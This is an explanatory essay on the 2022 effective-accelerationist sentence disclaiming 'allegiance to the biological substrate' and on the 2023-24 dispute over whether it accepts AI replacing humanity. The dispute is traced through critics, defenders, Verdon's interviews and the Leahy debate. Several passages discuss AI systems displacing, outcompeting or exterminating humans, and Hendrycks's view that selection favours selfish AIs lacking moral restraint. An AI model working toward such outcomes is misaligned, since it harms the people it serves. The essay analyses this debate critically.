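# "No particular allegiance to the biological substrate": what the e/acc sentence says and whether it accepts human replacement

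## July 2022: the post and the place of the sentence in it

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible with little central control, and they oppose people who want to slow AI down because they fear the consequences. By the end of 2023, the Silicon Valley investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

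Much of the argument about what e/acc wants is about one sentence from the movement's first summer, in which two of its founders declare that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...". A substrate is the physical material in which a mind or a living thing runs, such as brain cells or computer chips. Critics take the sentence as proof that e/acc accepts AI replacing humanity, a view now often called AI successionism. Defenders think the sentence commits the movement to far less.

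Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the sentence on 10 July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a post on Jezos's Substack newsletter. Both names are pseudonyms; Forbes later identified Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. A newsletter had already set out the idea in May 2022 under four pseudonyms, including Jezos and Bayeslord. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter that same month, and several users replied asking what it was. The name began as a joke about effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI. In a live Twitter discussion in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that effective altruism was popular at the time and "we decided to troll them a bit".

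The authors describe the July text as "quickly put together point-form notes" that grew out of public and private conversations, which is a reason not to read too much into any single word. But they also present the notes as the basic thinking behind the movement, and subtitle them "a physics-first view" of its principles. The notes are easy to confuse with other e/acc texts. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes a manifesto that describes technocapitalism as an engine that "cannot be stopped" and expresses hope for "emergent consciousness to flourish"; neither phrase is in the July notes.

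The line about the substrate arrives only after some two dozen points on physics, evolution and markets, and it leans on them.

### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* opens with the physicist Jeremy England's work on what he calls dissipative adaptation. The authors write that life emerged because matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its environment, and so to preserve and copy itself. They then make the much larger claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Entropy is roughly disorder, and it grows as free energy is used up.

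Some of this is ordinary physics. A living thing is more orderly than the matter it grew from, which looks like a breach of the rule that total entropy rises. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, gives the usual answer: organisms draw free energy from their surroundings, and the disorder they create there outweighs the order they build. England wanted to know something more specific, namely which arrangements of matter tend to appear when an outside source keeps pushing energy in, as the sun does on Earth. His starting point was a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks set out in 1999, which compares a process with the same process run backwards:

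P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(ΔQ / kT)

ΔQ is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature of those surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat the process releases, the less likely it is to reverse. *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that checks the e/acc claim against England's papers, illustrates this with billiards. Balls that roll to a stop warm the cloth a little, and for the shot to rewind, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all that heat to the balls at the right moments.

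Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used the relation to compare two different futures. Suppose a system starts in state 1 and could end in state 2 or state 3. Then, approximately,

ln [P(1→2) / P(1→3)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln P(back) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ is the difference between the two outcomes. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements fit an outcome, so disorderly outcomes have a head start. P(back) is the chance of returning to the start, and it is high when few barriers stand in the way. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one run to the next. If two outcomes are level on the first two terms, the likelier one is the one whose formation releases more heat, and does so more reliably.

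Their simplest example is a particle that can hop left or right over a barrier. The right side stays still. On the left, an outside force makes the barrier and the energy of the state behind it rise and fall together, so that the chance of hopping back is the same from either side. The particle now hops left more often, by a factor of up to exp(ΔE/2kT), where ΔE is the resting height of the barrier. Only the leftward hops release heat. England suggests that something similar could lead driven matter to settle into shapes well tuned to absorb energy from their environment, even without reproduction or natural selection.

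Jezos and Bayeslord kept the tendency without its conditions. Perunov and colleagues state that a path which maximises average heat alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome", because the other terms can outweigh it. The theory does contain an exponential, but in Crooks's relation it compares the likelihood of a process with that of its reversal. As Marsh notes, following a referee, a path can be far likelier than its reverse and still be less likely than a different path from the same start. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation by England's own group in which a toy chemical system absorbed a great deal of work and ended up in states less able to absorb it. England had acknowledged in 2015 that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", in a passage that a reader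 quotes under the LessWrong essay.

Extending the claim to "the universe" is weaker still. England's results apply to a system with surroundings that absorb its heat and an outside force that supplies it with energy. A pond has both, but the universe as a whole, as far as anyone knows, has no such outside force. And if entropy were the measure, life would hardly count, since black holes hold vastly more of it than stars, planets and everything on them. A commenter on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that a civilisation using the whole energy output of the Milky Way would need more than three trillion years to produce as much entropy as it would prevent by stopping a single merger of two black holes of three solar masses each.

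### From physics to advice

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* builds the rest of its argument on the physics. It treats evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, because things that copy themselves use up free energy faster. It describes intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, which lets a creature spot patterns that help it get resources. It asserts without argument that consciousness comes with enough intelligence, as "a simple phase transition". Above single minds it places what it calls meta-organisms, such as companies and states, which compete with one another. It also calls capitalism "a form of intelligence", because capitalism steers resources towards those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. It credits this last idea to Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the older accelerationism from which e/acc takes half its name.

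Jezos and Bayeslord base their politics on a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within a population. They apply this to societies. They argue that regulators and planners reduce variety and use models too crude for a chaotic system, so a society under central control will adapt more slowly and eventually fall behind. When a new technology appears, they think it best to let the free market find uses for it. A fair amount of this argument, such as the point about crude models, doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

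The post then moves from describing what matter tends to do to recommending it. One goal of e/acc is to help the process accelerate, and the movement "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'" by leaning into a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations. Philosophers call this move the step from "is" to "ought", and it needs a premise about what is good, which the physics cannot supply. A change of vocabulary makes the gap easy to miss. In the opening points matter converts free energy into entropy, whereas in the point about the will of the universe civilisations convert it into "utility". Few people object to utility, but it does not follow from the physics the authors describe.

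Earlier thinkers drew the opposite lesson from similar physics. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed in 1912 a "thermodynamic imperative" that begins "Waste not free energy", and Robert Freitas later held that living beings should act to minimise the total entropy of the universe. Ostwald wanted to conserve free energy, whereas Jezos and Bayeslord want civilisation to seek it out and consume it on an ever larger scale.

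A reader posted the best-known form of the objection under the notes. In the reader's example, your mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat her but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that the disease should consume her and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body should feed younger living things. The doctor then spends the visit explaining nitrogen mineralisation. The reader asks, "Do you find the doc's argument persuasive?" The refusal is monstrous even if everything the doctor says about nitrogen is true.

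Another commenter tried to defend the argument against a similar objection about viruses. This reader wrote that the idea was never to let things happen because the universe wills them, but to recognise that life is the thing worth expanding, so whatever expands it is good and a virus that wipes out humans is bad. This position is better than the one in the post, but it is a value judgement and doesn't depend on the thermodynamics.

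*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises a different objection. If people can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, as they cannot with gravity, the preference cannot be very strong. Advice to accelerate is therefore pointless if acceleration is inevitable, and needs some other justification if it is optional. Some writers still argue from physics despite these objections. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) asks whether the growth of computing should stop, given the heat it puts into the biosphere, and answers with "an unequivocal no", arguing that the growth of complex systems is among the "physical imperatives of the universe".

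### The passage, line by line

The sentence about the substrate directly follows the mention of the will of the universe. The lines around it contain three claims that later readers often treat as one. *Neutrality* is the claim that value does not depend on biology, so a mind on chips could matter as much as a mind in a brain. The *forecast* is that intelligence will leave biology. *Endorsement* is the claim that people should hasten this change even if it harms humanity.

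Taken alone, the words that people usually quote from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* express only neutrality, with no prediction or instruction. They disclaim loyalty to a material, which is different from loyalty to a species, since a dog is biological and a human mind copied onto a computer would not be. Many people who don't want humanity replaced could agree with that.

The sentence continues after a comma with "in contrast to transhumanism". Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to improve themselves. The contrast is odd because Huberman, in *Transhumanism*, describes transhumanists as people who hope to create "a radically enhanced posthuman species and society", which hardly suggests attachment to flesh. Transhumanists also write about uploading, the transfer of a mind from brain to computer, though writers disagree about whether an uploaded mind would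 still count as human in their sense. The contrast works best if transhumanism means starting from human beings and improving them, while e/acc supporters would be equally content with minds that were never human. On that reading, these words, which are usually left out of the quotation, make it a little less innocent, because the sentence is then neutral about whether future minds descend from humans as well as about what they are made of.

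In the next line, the authors write that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists", meaning that they think intelligence should move beyond the human form. The previous sentence spoke for the whole movement, but this one covers only a faction and names one member, so it is a mistake to quote the two together as the creed of e/acc. In the same line, the authors forecast that in order to spread to the stars, consciousness and intelligence "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates". To transduce a signal is to carry it from one medium to another, as a microphone turns sound into current. The word suggests that something continues through the change, but leaves open whether that is any particular person or only consciousness in general.

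The post then recommends working directly on technologies that bring the transduction closer, calling this "one of the best ways" to speed up the growth of civilisation and intelligence. The next point adds that "we should seek to acquire substrate-independence", the ability of life or intelligence to exist in more than one kind of material, together with new sources of energy beyond the solar system, where most free energy lies. These two lines come closest to endorsing human replacement. They plainly call for haste, but they do not say the change should come even at humanity's cost, and the reason given is the preservation of life and intelligence. The "we" that should acquire substrate-independence also sounds more like a participant in the change than a victim of it.

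The authors then reply, in a harder tone, to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do at least what a human mind can do.) They repeat their forecast, now based on competition, that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". They also say there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligence, which is capable but has no inner experience, because conscious forms will outcompete it. This is the only place where they consider that the move away from biology might lose something of value, and it shows a limit to their neutrality, because they care whether the successors are conscious. Their reassurance is thin, and one commenter asked why a mind would need experience to optimise anything, and whether it might save energy by doing without it.

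The authors then return to transhumanism. They call treating it as the only moral path "awfully anthropocentric" and predict that people will one day look back on such views as they now look back on geocentrism. This restates their earlier neutrality more combatively. They add that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. That argument applies only to people who already have that goal, and the authors have given no reason to rank it above the welfare of those now living.

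Last, Jezos and Bayeslord argue that human intelligence would never have arisen if every species among humanity's ancestors had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself". This line is the strongest evidence for the charge that they endorse replacement, because in it they ask readers to see a new kind of mind as their descendant and to stop being afraid of it. The word "humanity" occurs only once in the body of the notes, right after this, where they warn against trying to "maintain humanity and civilization in our current state". Their objection there is to standing still, which is compatible with humans changing and surviving, but also with humans not surviving. A process that favours the better competitor has losers, and one reader pointed out in the comments that a human could not hope to last in an economy of competing AIs. Chimpanzees survived the evolutionary fork between their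 line and the human one, while Neanderthals, on a nearer branch, died out. Jezos and Bayeslord never say which outcome they expect for existing humans.

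## 2023: critics read the sentence as accepting extinction, and defenders reply

Jezos and Bayeslord wrote the 2022 notes for a small circle on Twitter, and the sentence about the substrate began to matter more widely once e/acc had powerful supporters. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which called for faster development of technology, above all AI. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* recounts that he named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. A month later OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Much of the press explained this as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists.

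Many of the people who now put "e/acc" in their profiles were not focused on the future of consciousness. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, told Studio Dirt that those who felt closest to the movement tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. Much of the criticism that autumn also did not address the substrate. Ezra Klein of the New York Times, quoted in Fortune (2023), complained of the movement's contempt for the rest of society. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's "same old impulses", and if that is right, a line of philosophy from 2022 reveals little about what e/acc supporters want. Mother Jones addressed the notes more directly. Its objection, which would hold even if AI were perfectly safe, was that a better world does not require new forms of consciousness, because remedies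 for problems such as maternal mortality and homelessness already exist and lack only funding.

### From replacement to extinction

In November 2023, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* made the accusation about extinction most bluntly. It opens by asking whether machines should exterminate and fully replace humanity. It describes e/acc as an effort to speed up AGI by any means necessary while preventing any government or other party from controlling the process. It concludes that, for anyone who takes AGI seriously, "the aim is to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by ...".

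The essay adds that most of the movement is less explicit and less clear-minded, and uses AGI as "a sort of political totem". Its author pressed accelerationists on the point and heard two kinds of answer. Optimists said that technology had always been good for people and that AI would be the best technology yet, but they showed little curiosity about how anyone would control it. The "honest extinctionists" said that technology had served humans well because humans had a monopoly on intelligence, that AGI would end that monopoly, and that people might as well accelerate. Some of them said that "we" would have to improve ourselves to survive, which the author thought amounted to the same thing.

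The argument depends on the premise, which the essay states outright, that if AGI is possible, it is deadly. People who reject this premise and push AI forward may be making a terrible mistake, but they are not aiming for extinction. Self-improvement is also not necessarily extinction, since humans who had changed themselves to survive would still exist. The 2022 notes' call for substrate-independence seems to refer to something like this.

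Palladium's argument is stronger when it turns to Nick Land, who wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future" and regards people as a temporary host for capitalism. Jezos and Bayeslord credit Land with their view of capitalism, and they also share his belief that the universe, from thermodynamics up to economics, is set up to produce ever more intelligence. But the contempt for human survival is Land's, and they could adopt his theory without it.

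### Forbes names Verdon

On 1 December 2023 the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White identified Jezos as Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices and found a match. Forbes said the public had an interest in knowing. The next day, Pirate Wires (2023) protested that Baker-White had revealed the name against Verdon's wishes and had published an interview he gave "under extreme emotional duress".

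The disclosure made the sentence more serious because it showed that the one posthumanist named in the notes was running an AI hardware company, Extropic. The company had raised $14.1 million, and its announcement, quoted in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), promised "the ultimate substrate for generative AI in the physical world". The announcement uses "substrate" as an engineering term, but critics could now point out that a man with no allegiance to the biological substrate was building an artificial one.

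Five days after the Forbes article, Ellen Huet of Bloomberg called some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling". Huet singled out Verdon's posthumanism and the view that natural selection could lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. Those ideas come from the lines after the sentence, so criticizing them was fairer than criticizing the sentence itself. But they are a forecast about dominance, and a species can lose its dominance without dying out.

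The philosopher Émile Torres quoted the sentence on 14 December in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, and attacked its second half. Torres wrote that most transhumanists "have no allegiance to the biological substrate, either", because they hope to create or become a new species, which may be entirely nonbiological. Torres found the same hope among the effective altruists who worry most about the far future. Toby Ord, one of their leaders, has written that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers it a catastrophe if machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and the machines lack consciousness. Torres therefore called the quarrel between effective accelerationism and effective altruism a family dispute, and considered both movements dangerous.

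If the sentence means that Verdon accepts human extinction, then many of his critics accept it too. Torres's article also contains evidence that Verdon cares whether humans survive. It quotes him and his colleagues as wanting transport "so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth" and policies to "increase human flourishing". Verdon was also "bullish" about joining people with machines, which he called the "transhumanist path forward", although he had defined his movement against transhumanism.

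### Mowshowitz's accusation

In December 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its dangers, condemned Forbes for unmasking Verdon. He also argued that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and believes that this would be good. Mowshowitz wrote that only a small minority of people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, "perhaps roughly 15%", endorsed such a position, and that most would prefer people to survive.

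The 15% is best treated as Mowshowitz's rough figure, because he attributes it to surveys without giving their size, their date or the question they asked. The question matters a great deal because a supporter might agree that AI will one day succeed humanity and still refuse to call the death of everyone alive acceptable.

The evidence about Verdon himself was also open to dispute. One reader thought that one of his tweets implied "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction". Truthdig also quotes Verdon putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", which fits badly with the charge that he accepted extinction. He could have held both views if he would not count the end of humanity as a catastrophe so long as other minds carried on. His description of e/acc's aim as reducing existential risk "to life itself, as a whole" gives some support to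 this reading. But his remark about AGI, as quoted, doesn't make clear which disaster he meant, so it neither proves nor refutes the charge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AGI will kill everyone, saw little for the two sides to debate. They seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes, but differed over whether the outcomes were good. Mowshowitz agreed that this was where they differed. Yudkowsky's understanding was that Jezos did not care enough about the prediction of doom to dispute it, and was happy as long as entropy rose faster than it otherwise would. A reader of *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on the row, replied, "This isn't what Beff believes at all." This reader said that e/acc treats entropy the way Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, treats money, as a strong sign of being on the right track but not as good in itself.

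Yudkowsky disagrees with the 2022 notes about outcomes, not about the substrate. He predicts that the AI that wipes out humanity "will not want other happy minds around, or even to become happy itself", whereas Jezos and Bayeslord expect conscious minds to win. He could accept the sentence himself, since, as *Unpicking Extinction* points out, he has made clear that his view does not depend on preserving biological humans.

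He also described the kind of position he would have liked to hear from the other side. Someone who held it would predict that AIs of almost any design will care about other sentient minds and will raise any human who asks to equality with themselves, and would back off if shown to be wrong. One of Mowshowitz's readers answered that, with caveats, this was "pretty much what I actually believe". The reader rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

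Another reader replied that even if every highly intelligent mind were kind, an engineer could put one in a simulation, keep asking it what a hypothetical AI devoted to making paperclips would do next, and have a machine carry out each answer. The machine would then behave exactly like an unkind superintelligence.

### What the defenders said

In the comments on Mowshowitz's article, Verdon's defenders treated the sentence as evidence for their side. One accused Mowshowitz of not being curious about Verdon's own views and quoted most of the 2022 passage, including the line about the substrate. Another shared a long defence by a friend who identified with neither e/acc nor effective altruism.

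The friend observed that the sentence could have come from the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, since so many of them think that a brain could run on a computer "with no losses whatsoever". The friend wrote that it was "horrifically disingenuous" to infer from such a view that someone would accept murderous AI. This succeeds as a defence of the sentence alone, but it is a weaker defence of Verdon, because he could share the rationalists' premise without sharing their wish to keep humans alive, and his critics could also point to the lines about hastening the change.

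Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who has been an extropian since the 1990s, defended the passage in his Turing Church essay. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines extropians as people who believe that "we" should settle space and "create or become" many kinds of posthuman mind. Prisco quoted the sentence, mostly agreed with it, and added that we will eventually have to move to new substrates to spread through the universe. He still wanted humans to expand into the solar system this century, "to keep the spirit alive and strong". His wish for human expansion is sincere, but a reason based on morale would not guarantee humans a place once machines became better at space travel.

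Another reply was that the quarrel is partly about words. A reader who would be happy to live as an upload pointed out that Verdon would call such a life posthuman, while others would call it transhuman, and suspected that this explained "some chunk of the hatred". It probably did, but the phrase "create or become" also covers a real difference, because people who become posthuman minds survive in some form, while people who create them may not. A transhumanist who commented on the 2022 notes cared about this difference, insisting that transhumanism opposes the restrictions on life, not existing life itself, and adding "Don't lump us in with these crazies."

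Verdon's own writing best supports the defence that he values consciousness. According to the friend, Verdon said he didn't expect AI to exterminate people, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Truthdig quotes Verdon and a colleague as calling the loss of consciousness from the universe "the absolute worst outcome". This is a good answer to the objection that he would accept any machine that uses enough energy.

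But it gives humans no special protection, as the friend accepted. If people stopped having enough children, or an asteroid killed them all, e/acc would count it as good that AI survived. Plenty of people outside the movement would agree about the asteroid. The case is harder if the AIs cause the extinction, outnumber the people they replace, and are just as conscious. Besides, the fact that an outcome would be bad is no reason to expect it won't happen. One reader drew the opposite practical lesson from Verdon's values, arguing that the first AGI will probably not be conscious, so anyone who wants to preserve consciousness should be in less of a hurry to build it.

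The friend expected the market to produce a good outcome. If competition steers technology towards what people value, the friend argued, acceleration will not lead to killing off humanity, because that would be an economic loss as well as a moral one. The friend called this "alignment by default". The argument is plausible as long as humans are the customers and the owners. In an economy where AIs did the work and traded with one another, a firm could prosper without human buyers.

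The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to work against people. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, he argues that AI systems will vary and spread quickly under competitive pressure, and that selection may favour selfish ones that lack the kinship and moral norms that have restrained humans. The essay adds that such systems might fight one another and waste the resources that e/acc wants civilisation to use, so e/acc would fail by its own standard. The defence therefore depends on a forecast about markets, which a person can reject while accepting everything in the sentence about the substrate.

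### Four futures

It helps to try the sentence on particular cases. The table applies it, read as neutrality and nothing more, to four possible futures.

| Future | What the sentence alone implies | What the charge has to add |
|---|---|---|
| *Uploaded*: humans move onto computers | Running on chips does not make their lives worth less | An upload is only a copy, and the original person dies |
| *Side by side*: humans live among conscious AIs | The AIs do not count for less because they run on chips | The arrangement will not last, and e/acc accepts that humans will lose |
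| *Conscious heirs*: humans are extinct and conscious AIs remain | The heirs' material is no objection to them; nothing follows about the deaths | The heirs make up for the deaths, and e/acc knowingly hastens this future |
| *Empty machines*: humans are extinct and the AIs feel nothing | Nothing in favour of this future | E/acc is wrong that conscious minds will win, and would take the risk anyway |

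Whether *uploaded* is a good future depends on what it takes for a person to survive, which the sentence doesn't address. The friend who defended Verdon suspected that substrate might matter "quite a bit", and would upload only after personally testing artificial neurons in a reversible migration. A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* was less concerned, and thought that if all of humanity gradually turned into something else, this would be extinction only in the biologist's sense and would not be bad.

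Most of the dispute is about *conscious heirs*. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres later distinguished this kind of extinction from the kind that philosophical pessimists want, in which no creatures like us remain. Suppose that *side by side* contains 10 billion humans and 90 billion conscious AIs, that *conscious heirs* contains 100 billion conscious AIs, and that every life is equally good. Two people can accept the sentence without contradiction and still rank these futures differently. One who cares only about the total good will rank them as equal, and will prefer *conscious heirs* if it contains even one more AI. One who thinks it wrong to let 10 billion people be killed for the sake of their replacements will prefer *side by side*, regardless of what anyone is made of.

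To derive the charge from the sentence, a critic therefore needs to show that Verdon cares only about totals. The notes come close to this view in describing an increase in the amount of intelligence in the universe, but they are still compatible with caring about the people already here. The critic also needs to show that acceleration makes *conscious heirs* likely, and that Verdon believes this and supports acceleration anyway. Mowshowitz made that claim about Verdon's beliefs, based on evidence from outside the sentence.

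How humans disappear also matters. *Unpicking Extinction* argues for delaying extinction in any case, because it is irreversible and rules out every other choice. One reader of the essay thought a gradual change harmless but found it hard to see "anyone who would murder me as a worthy successor". A critic who wants to show that Verdon accepts a violent end for humans has more to prove than one who says he accepts only a gradual one.

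*Empty machines* would be a disaster by Verdon's own standard, so critics can at most allege recklessness here. That allegation has some force because the notes' reassurance about "zombie" intelligence is untested. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article said they had seen no evidence, or even a properly testable prediction, on either side of that question.

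## December 2023 to 2024: Verdon explains himself and debates Connor Leahy

After Forbes named Verdon, interviewers could ask him directly what he expected to happen to people. The podcaster Lex Fridman did so on 29 December 2023. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman suggests that AI might carry the flame of consciousness forward and asks whether Verdon is concerned that it will replace humans.

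Verdon answered with an example from his own career. As a physicist, he had come to think that people would not understand the universe with only pen and paper, and that "letting go of a bit of agency" to machines gave them far more leverage. He saw humanity facing the same choice. "We may dilute ourselves, right?" he said, because many workers might be AIs, but he thought people who combined with AI would be acting in their own interest and would prosper. He said humans would most likely augment themselves, and he expected them to coexist with AI "that is not anchored to anything biological".

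This is the *side by side* future, except that the humans are altered, and it contradicts the claim that Verdon expected AI to replace humanity. Dilution is also different from extinction. If 10 billion people live alongside 10 billion AIs, and the AIs multiply to 990 billion, the human share of minds falls from half to one in a hundred even if nobody dies. Verdon did not discuss how much such a minority could still decide for itself.

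Verdon also said that civilisation will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth", so humans will keep their place only if humans with AI grow at least as fast as AI alone. Fridman brought up Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over people. Verdon replied that people are doing the selecting, since only the models that customers find useful keep running, and he compared this to the way humans turned wolves into dogs. All he said about the partnership between humans and AI was that "it's not clear to me that pure AI would select out that combination". That remark expresses doubt about the threat but gives no reason to expect people to win. The comparison with dogs holds while humans do the selecting, but Hendrycks is worried about what happens when they no longer do.

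Verdon relied on the law as well as the market. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, which would push customers towards reliable products. This is a more definite safeguard than anything in the 2022 notes, and it could work well for ordinary accidents. It would be less effective against larger disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

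Fridman then asked Verdon for his p(doom), the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. Verdon declined to give one, arguing that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic world and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures. This answer counts against Mowshowitz's claim that Verdon thinks his own programme would probably kill everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in the interview that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically". If chaos prevents anyone from estimating the chance of doom, it also prevents them from dismissing it. A general tendency towards growth also would not determine which creatures grow.

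### What became of the 2022 wording

Verdon repeated the idea of the sentence on the biological substrate, though he did not quote it and Fridman did not ask about it. He said that the notion of life should become "less anthropocentric or biocentric", and he disliked the term AGI because it treats human-like intelligence as the general kind. When Fridman worried about swarms of anonymous bots, Verdon accepted that platforms should mark which accounts are human, but asked why anyone should "restrict free speech to biological intelligences only". This went further than the 2022 sentence, which does not mention rights.

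Verdon repeated the comparison with geocentrism, a taunt in 2022, in a gentler form. He granted that it is "a bit scary" for humans to learn that they are not at the centre of the space of possible minds, but said they had survived the same lesson in astronomy and gained from it, for example through satellites that warn of solar flares. He also justified acceleration by a "responsibility to the future humans" whom a larger civilisation could support, whereas the notes spoke of preserving life and intelligence. His forecast softened too. The notes say that intelligence will have to leave biology to reach the stars, but in 2023 he expected coexistence. Both could be true if the first is about the distant future and the second about the coming decades, but he did not say so.

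Verdon now described the notes as tentative. He told Fridman that they were "kind of my experimentation" with applying thermodynamics to the world. On 4 February 2024, in a live talk transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he said he had written them "just as a set of notes for myself". That is hard to reconcile with a post that two people signed and presented as the principles and tenets of a movement. He did not retract anything in the post.

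Verdon restated the core argument to Fridman. He said a thermodynamic process of adaptation had produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". This time he made the value judgement openly, but later in the interview he returned to physics. He compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people obey whether or not they believe in it, and said that e/acc was "just trying to point out what is".

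A remark from the live Twitter discussion of March 2023 would add little to the critics' case. In the transcript on diyhpl.us, Verdon says that he "had some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" when he worked in physics, then immediately turns to his anonymous accounts. The remark suggests that his posthumanism is older than the movement. It also combines two labels that the 2022 notes contrast, though the transcript reads like typed notes and the slash may be the typist's.

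Verdon's remarks about his own death are closer in spirit to the 2022 notes. When Fridman asked whether he would want to be immortal, Verdon said no. He would like people to live longer, but "Everything must die at some point", including companies and empires, because things that last forever harden and the system stops adapting. He did not consider himself "an optimum that needs to stick around forever", and he expected better versions of himself, perhaps "Genetic forks, or other". The same word appears in the notes, in an argument against fear of "evolutionary forks". Accepting his own death does not mean he accepts anyone else's, and most people hope their descendants will outlive them. Still, "everything" would seem to include species, and Verdon did not exempt humans.

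Other accounts from the period present e/acc as optimistic about people. Lonsdale introduces his interview with Verdon, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, by describing e/acc as an answer to "degrowth and doomer movements" and as compatible with religion. His introduction does not mention posthuman minds. Lonsdale is a friendly host, but an opponent gave a similar summary. Liron Shapira, who thinks doom extremely likely, debated Verdon and Bayeslord in September 2023. Doom Debates released the recording as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), and its description says e/acc supporters think superintelligence is "unlikely to disempower humanity".

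So Verdon kept the neutrality of the 2022 sentence, softened the forecast that came after it, and withdrew neither.

### Leahy asks what growth is for

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and campaigns against building AGI, questioned Verdon more persistently in a three-hour debate. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released it on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, billing Leahy as the world's "second-most famous AI doomer". For much of the first two hours, Leahy tried to find out whether Verdon values growth for its own sake and what he would give up for it.

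A LessWrong review, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, paraphrases their exchange about "is" and "ought". Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. Leahy said he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, then answered that evolution had hard-coded it in humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing "is" and "ought".

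Leahy had a point, though the reviewer, who leans towards e/acc in practice, thought he was just throwing around a rationalist catchphrase. Evolution may explain why people like friendship, but that gives them no reason to value friendship only as far as it serves growth. Evolution presumably also explains why some people are so keen on growth, so if the argument worked, it would demote growth as well.

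About forty minutes later Verdon said that e/acc is about maximising free energy, not entropy, and Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the false vacuum. Physicists use "false vacuum" for the possibility that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If it fell to a lower one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reviewer called the question bad faith. One commenter thought it fair, because people who say they value something usually leave room for exceptions, whereas Verdon claims support from Crooks's relation, whose exponential allows none. Another asked how anyone would harness the energy of a decaying vacuum, since free energy has to be usable. That is a good answer to what Verdon said in the debate, but it helps less with his writings, which a third reader took to be about the rate at which civilisation uses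 up free energy.

The reviewer complained more broadly that any value looks absurd when an opponent pushes it far enough. For example, someone who wants to stop AI would have to welcome human extinction, since that would also stop AI. A commenter replied that stopping AI is only a means, which people drop when it no longer serves their ends, whereas Verdon presents growth as the end itself.

If he does, the objection is serious. But according to Mowshowitz's notes on the debate, Verdon admitted, briefly but clearly, that free energy and growth are not the only things he values for their own sake. So his liking for growth doesn't by itself prove that he would trade humanity for more of it. The admission leaves open what his other values are and how much growth it would take to outweigh them.

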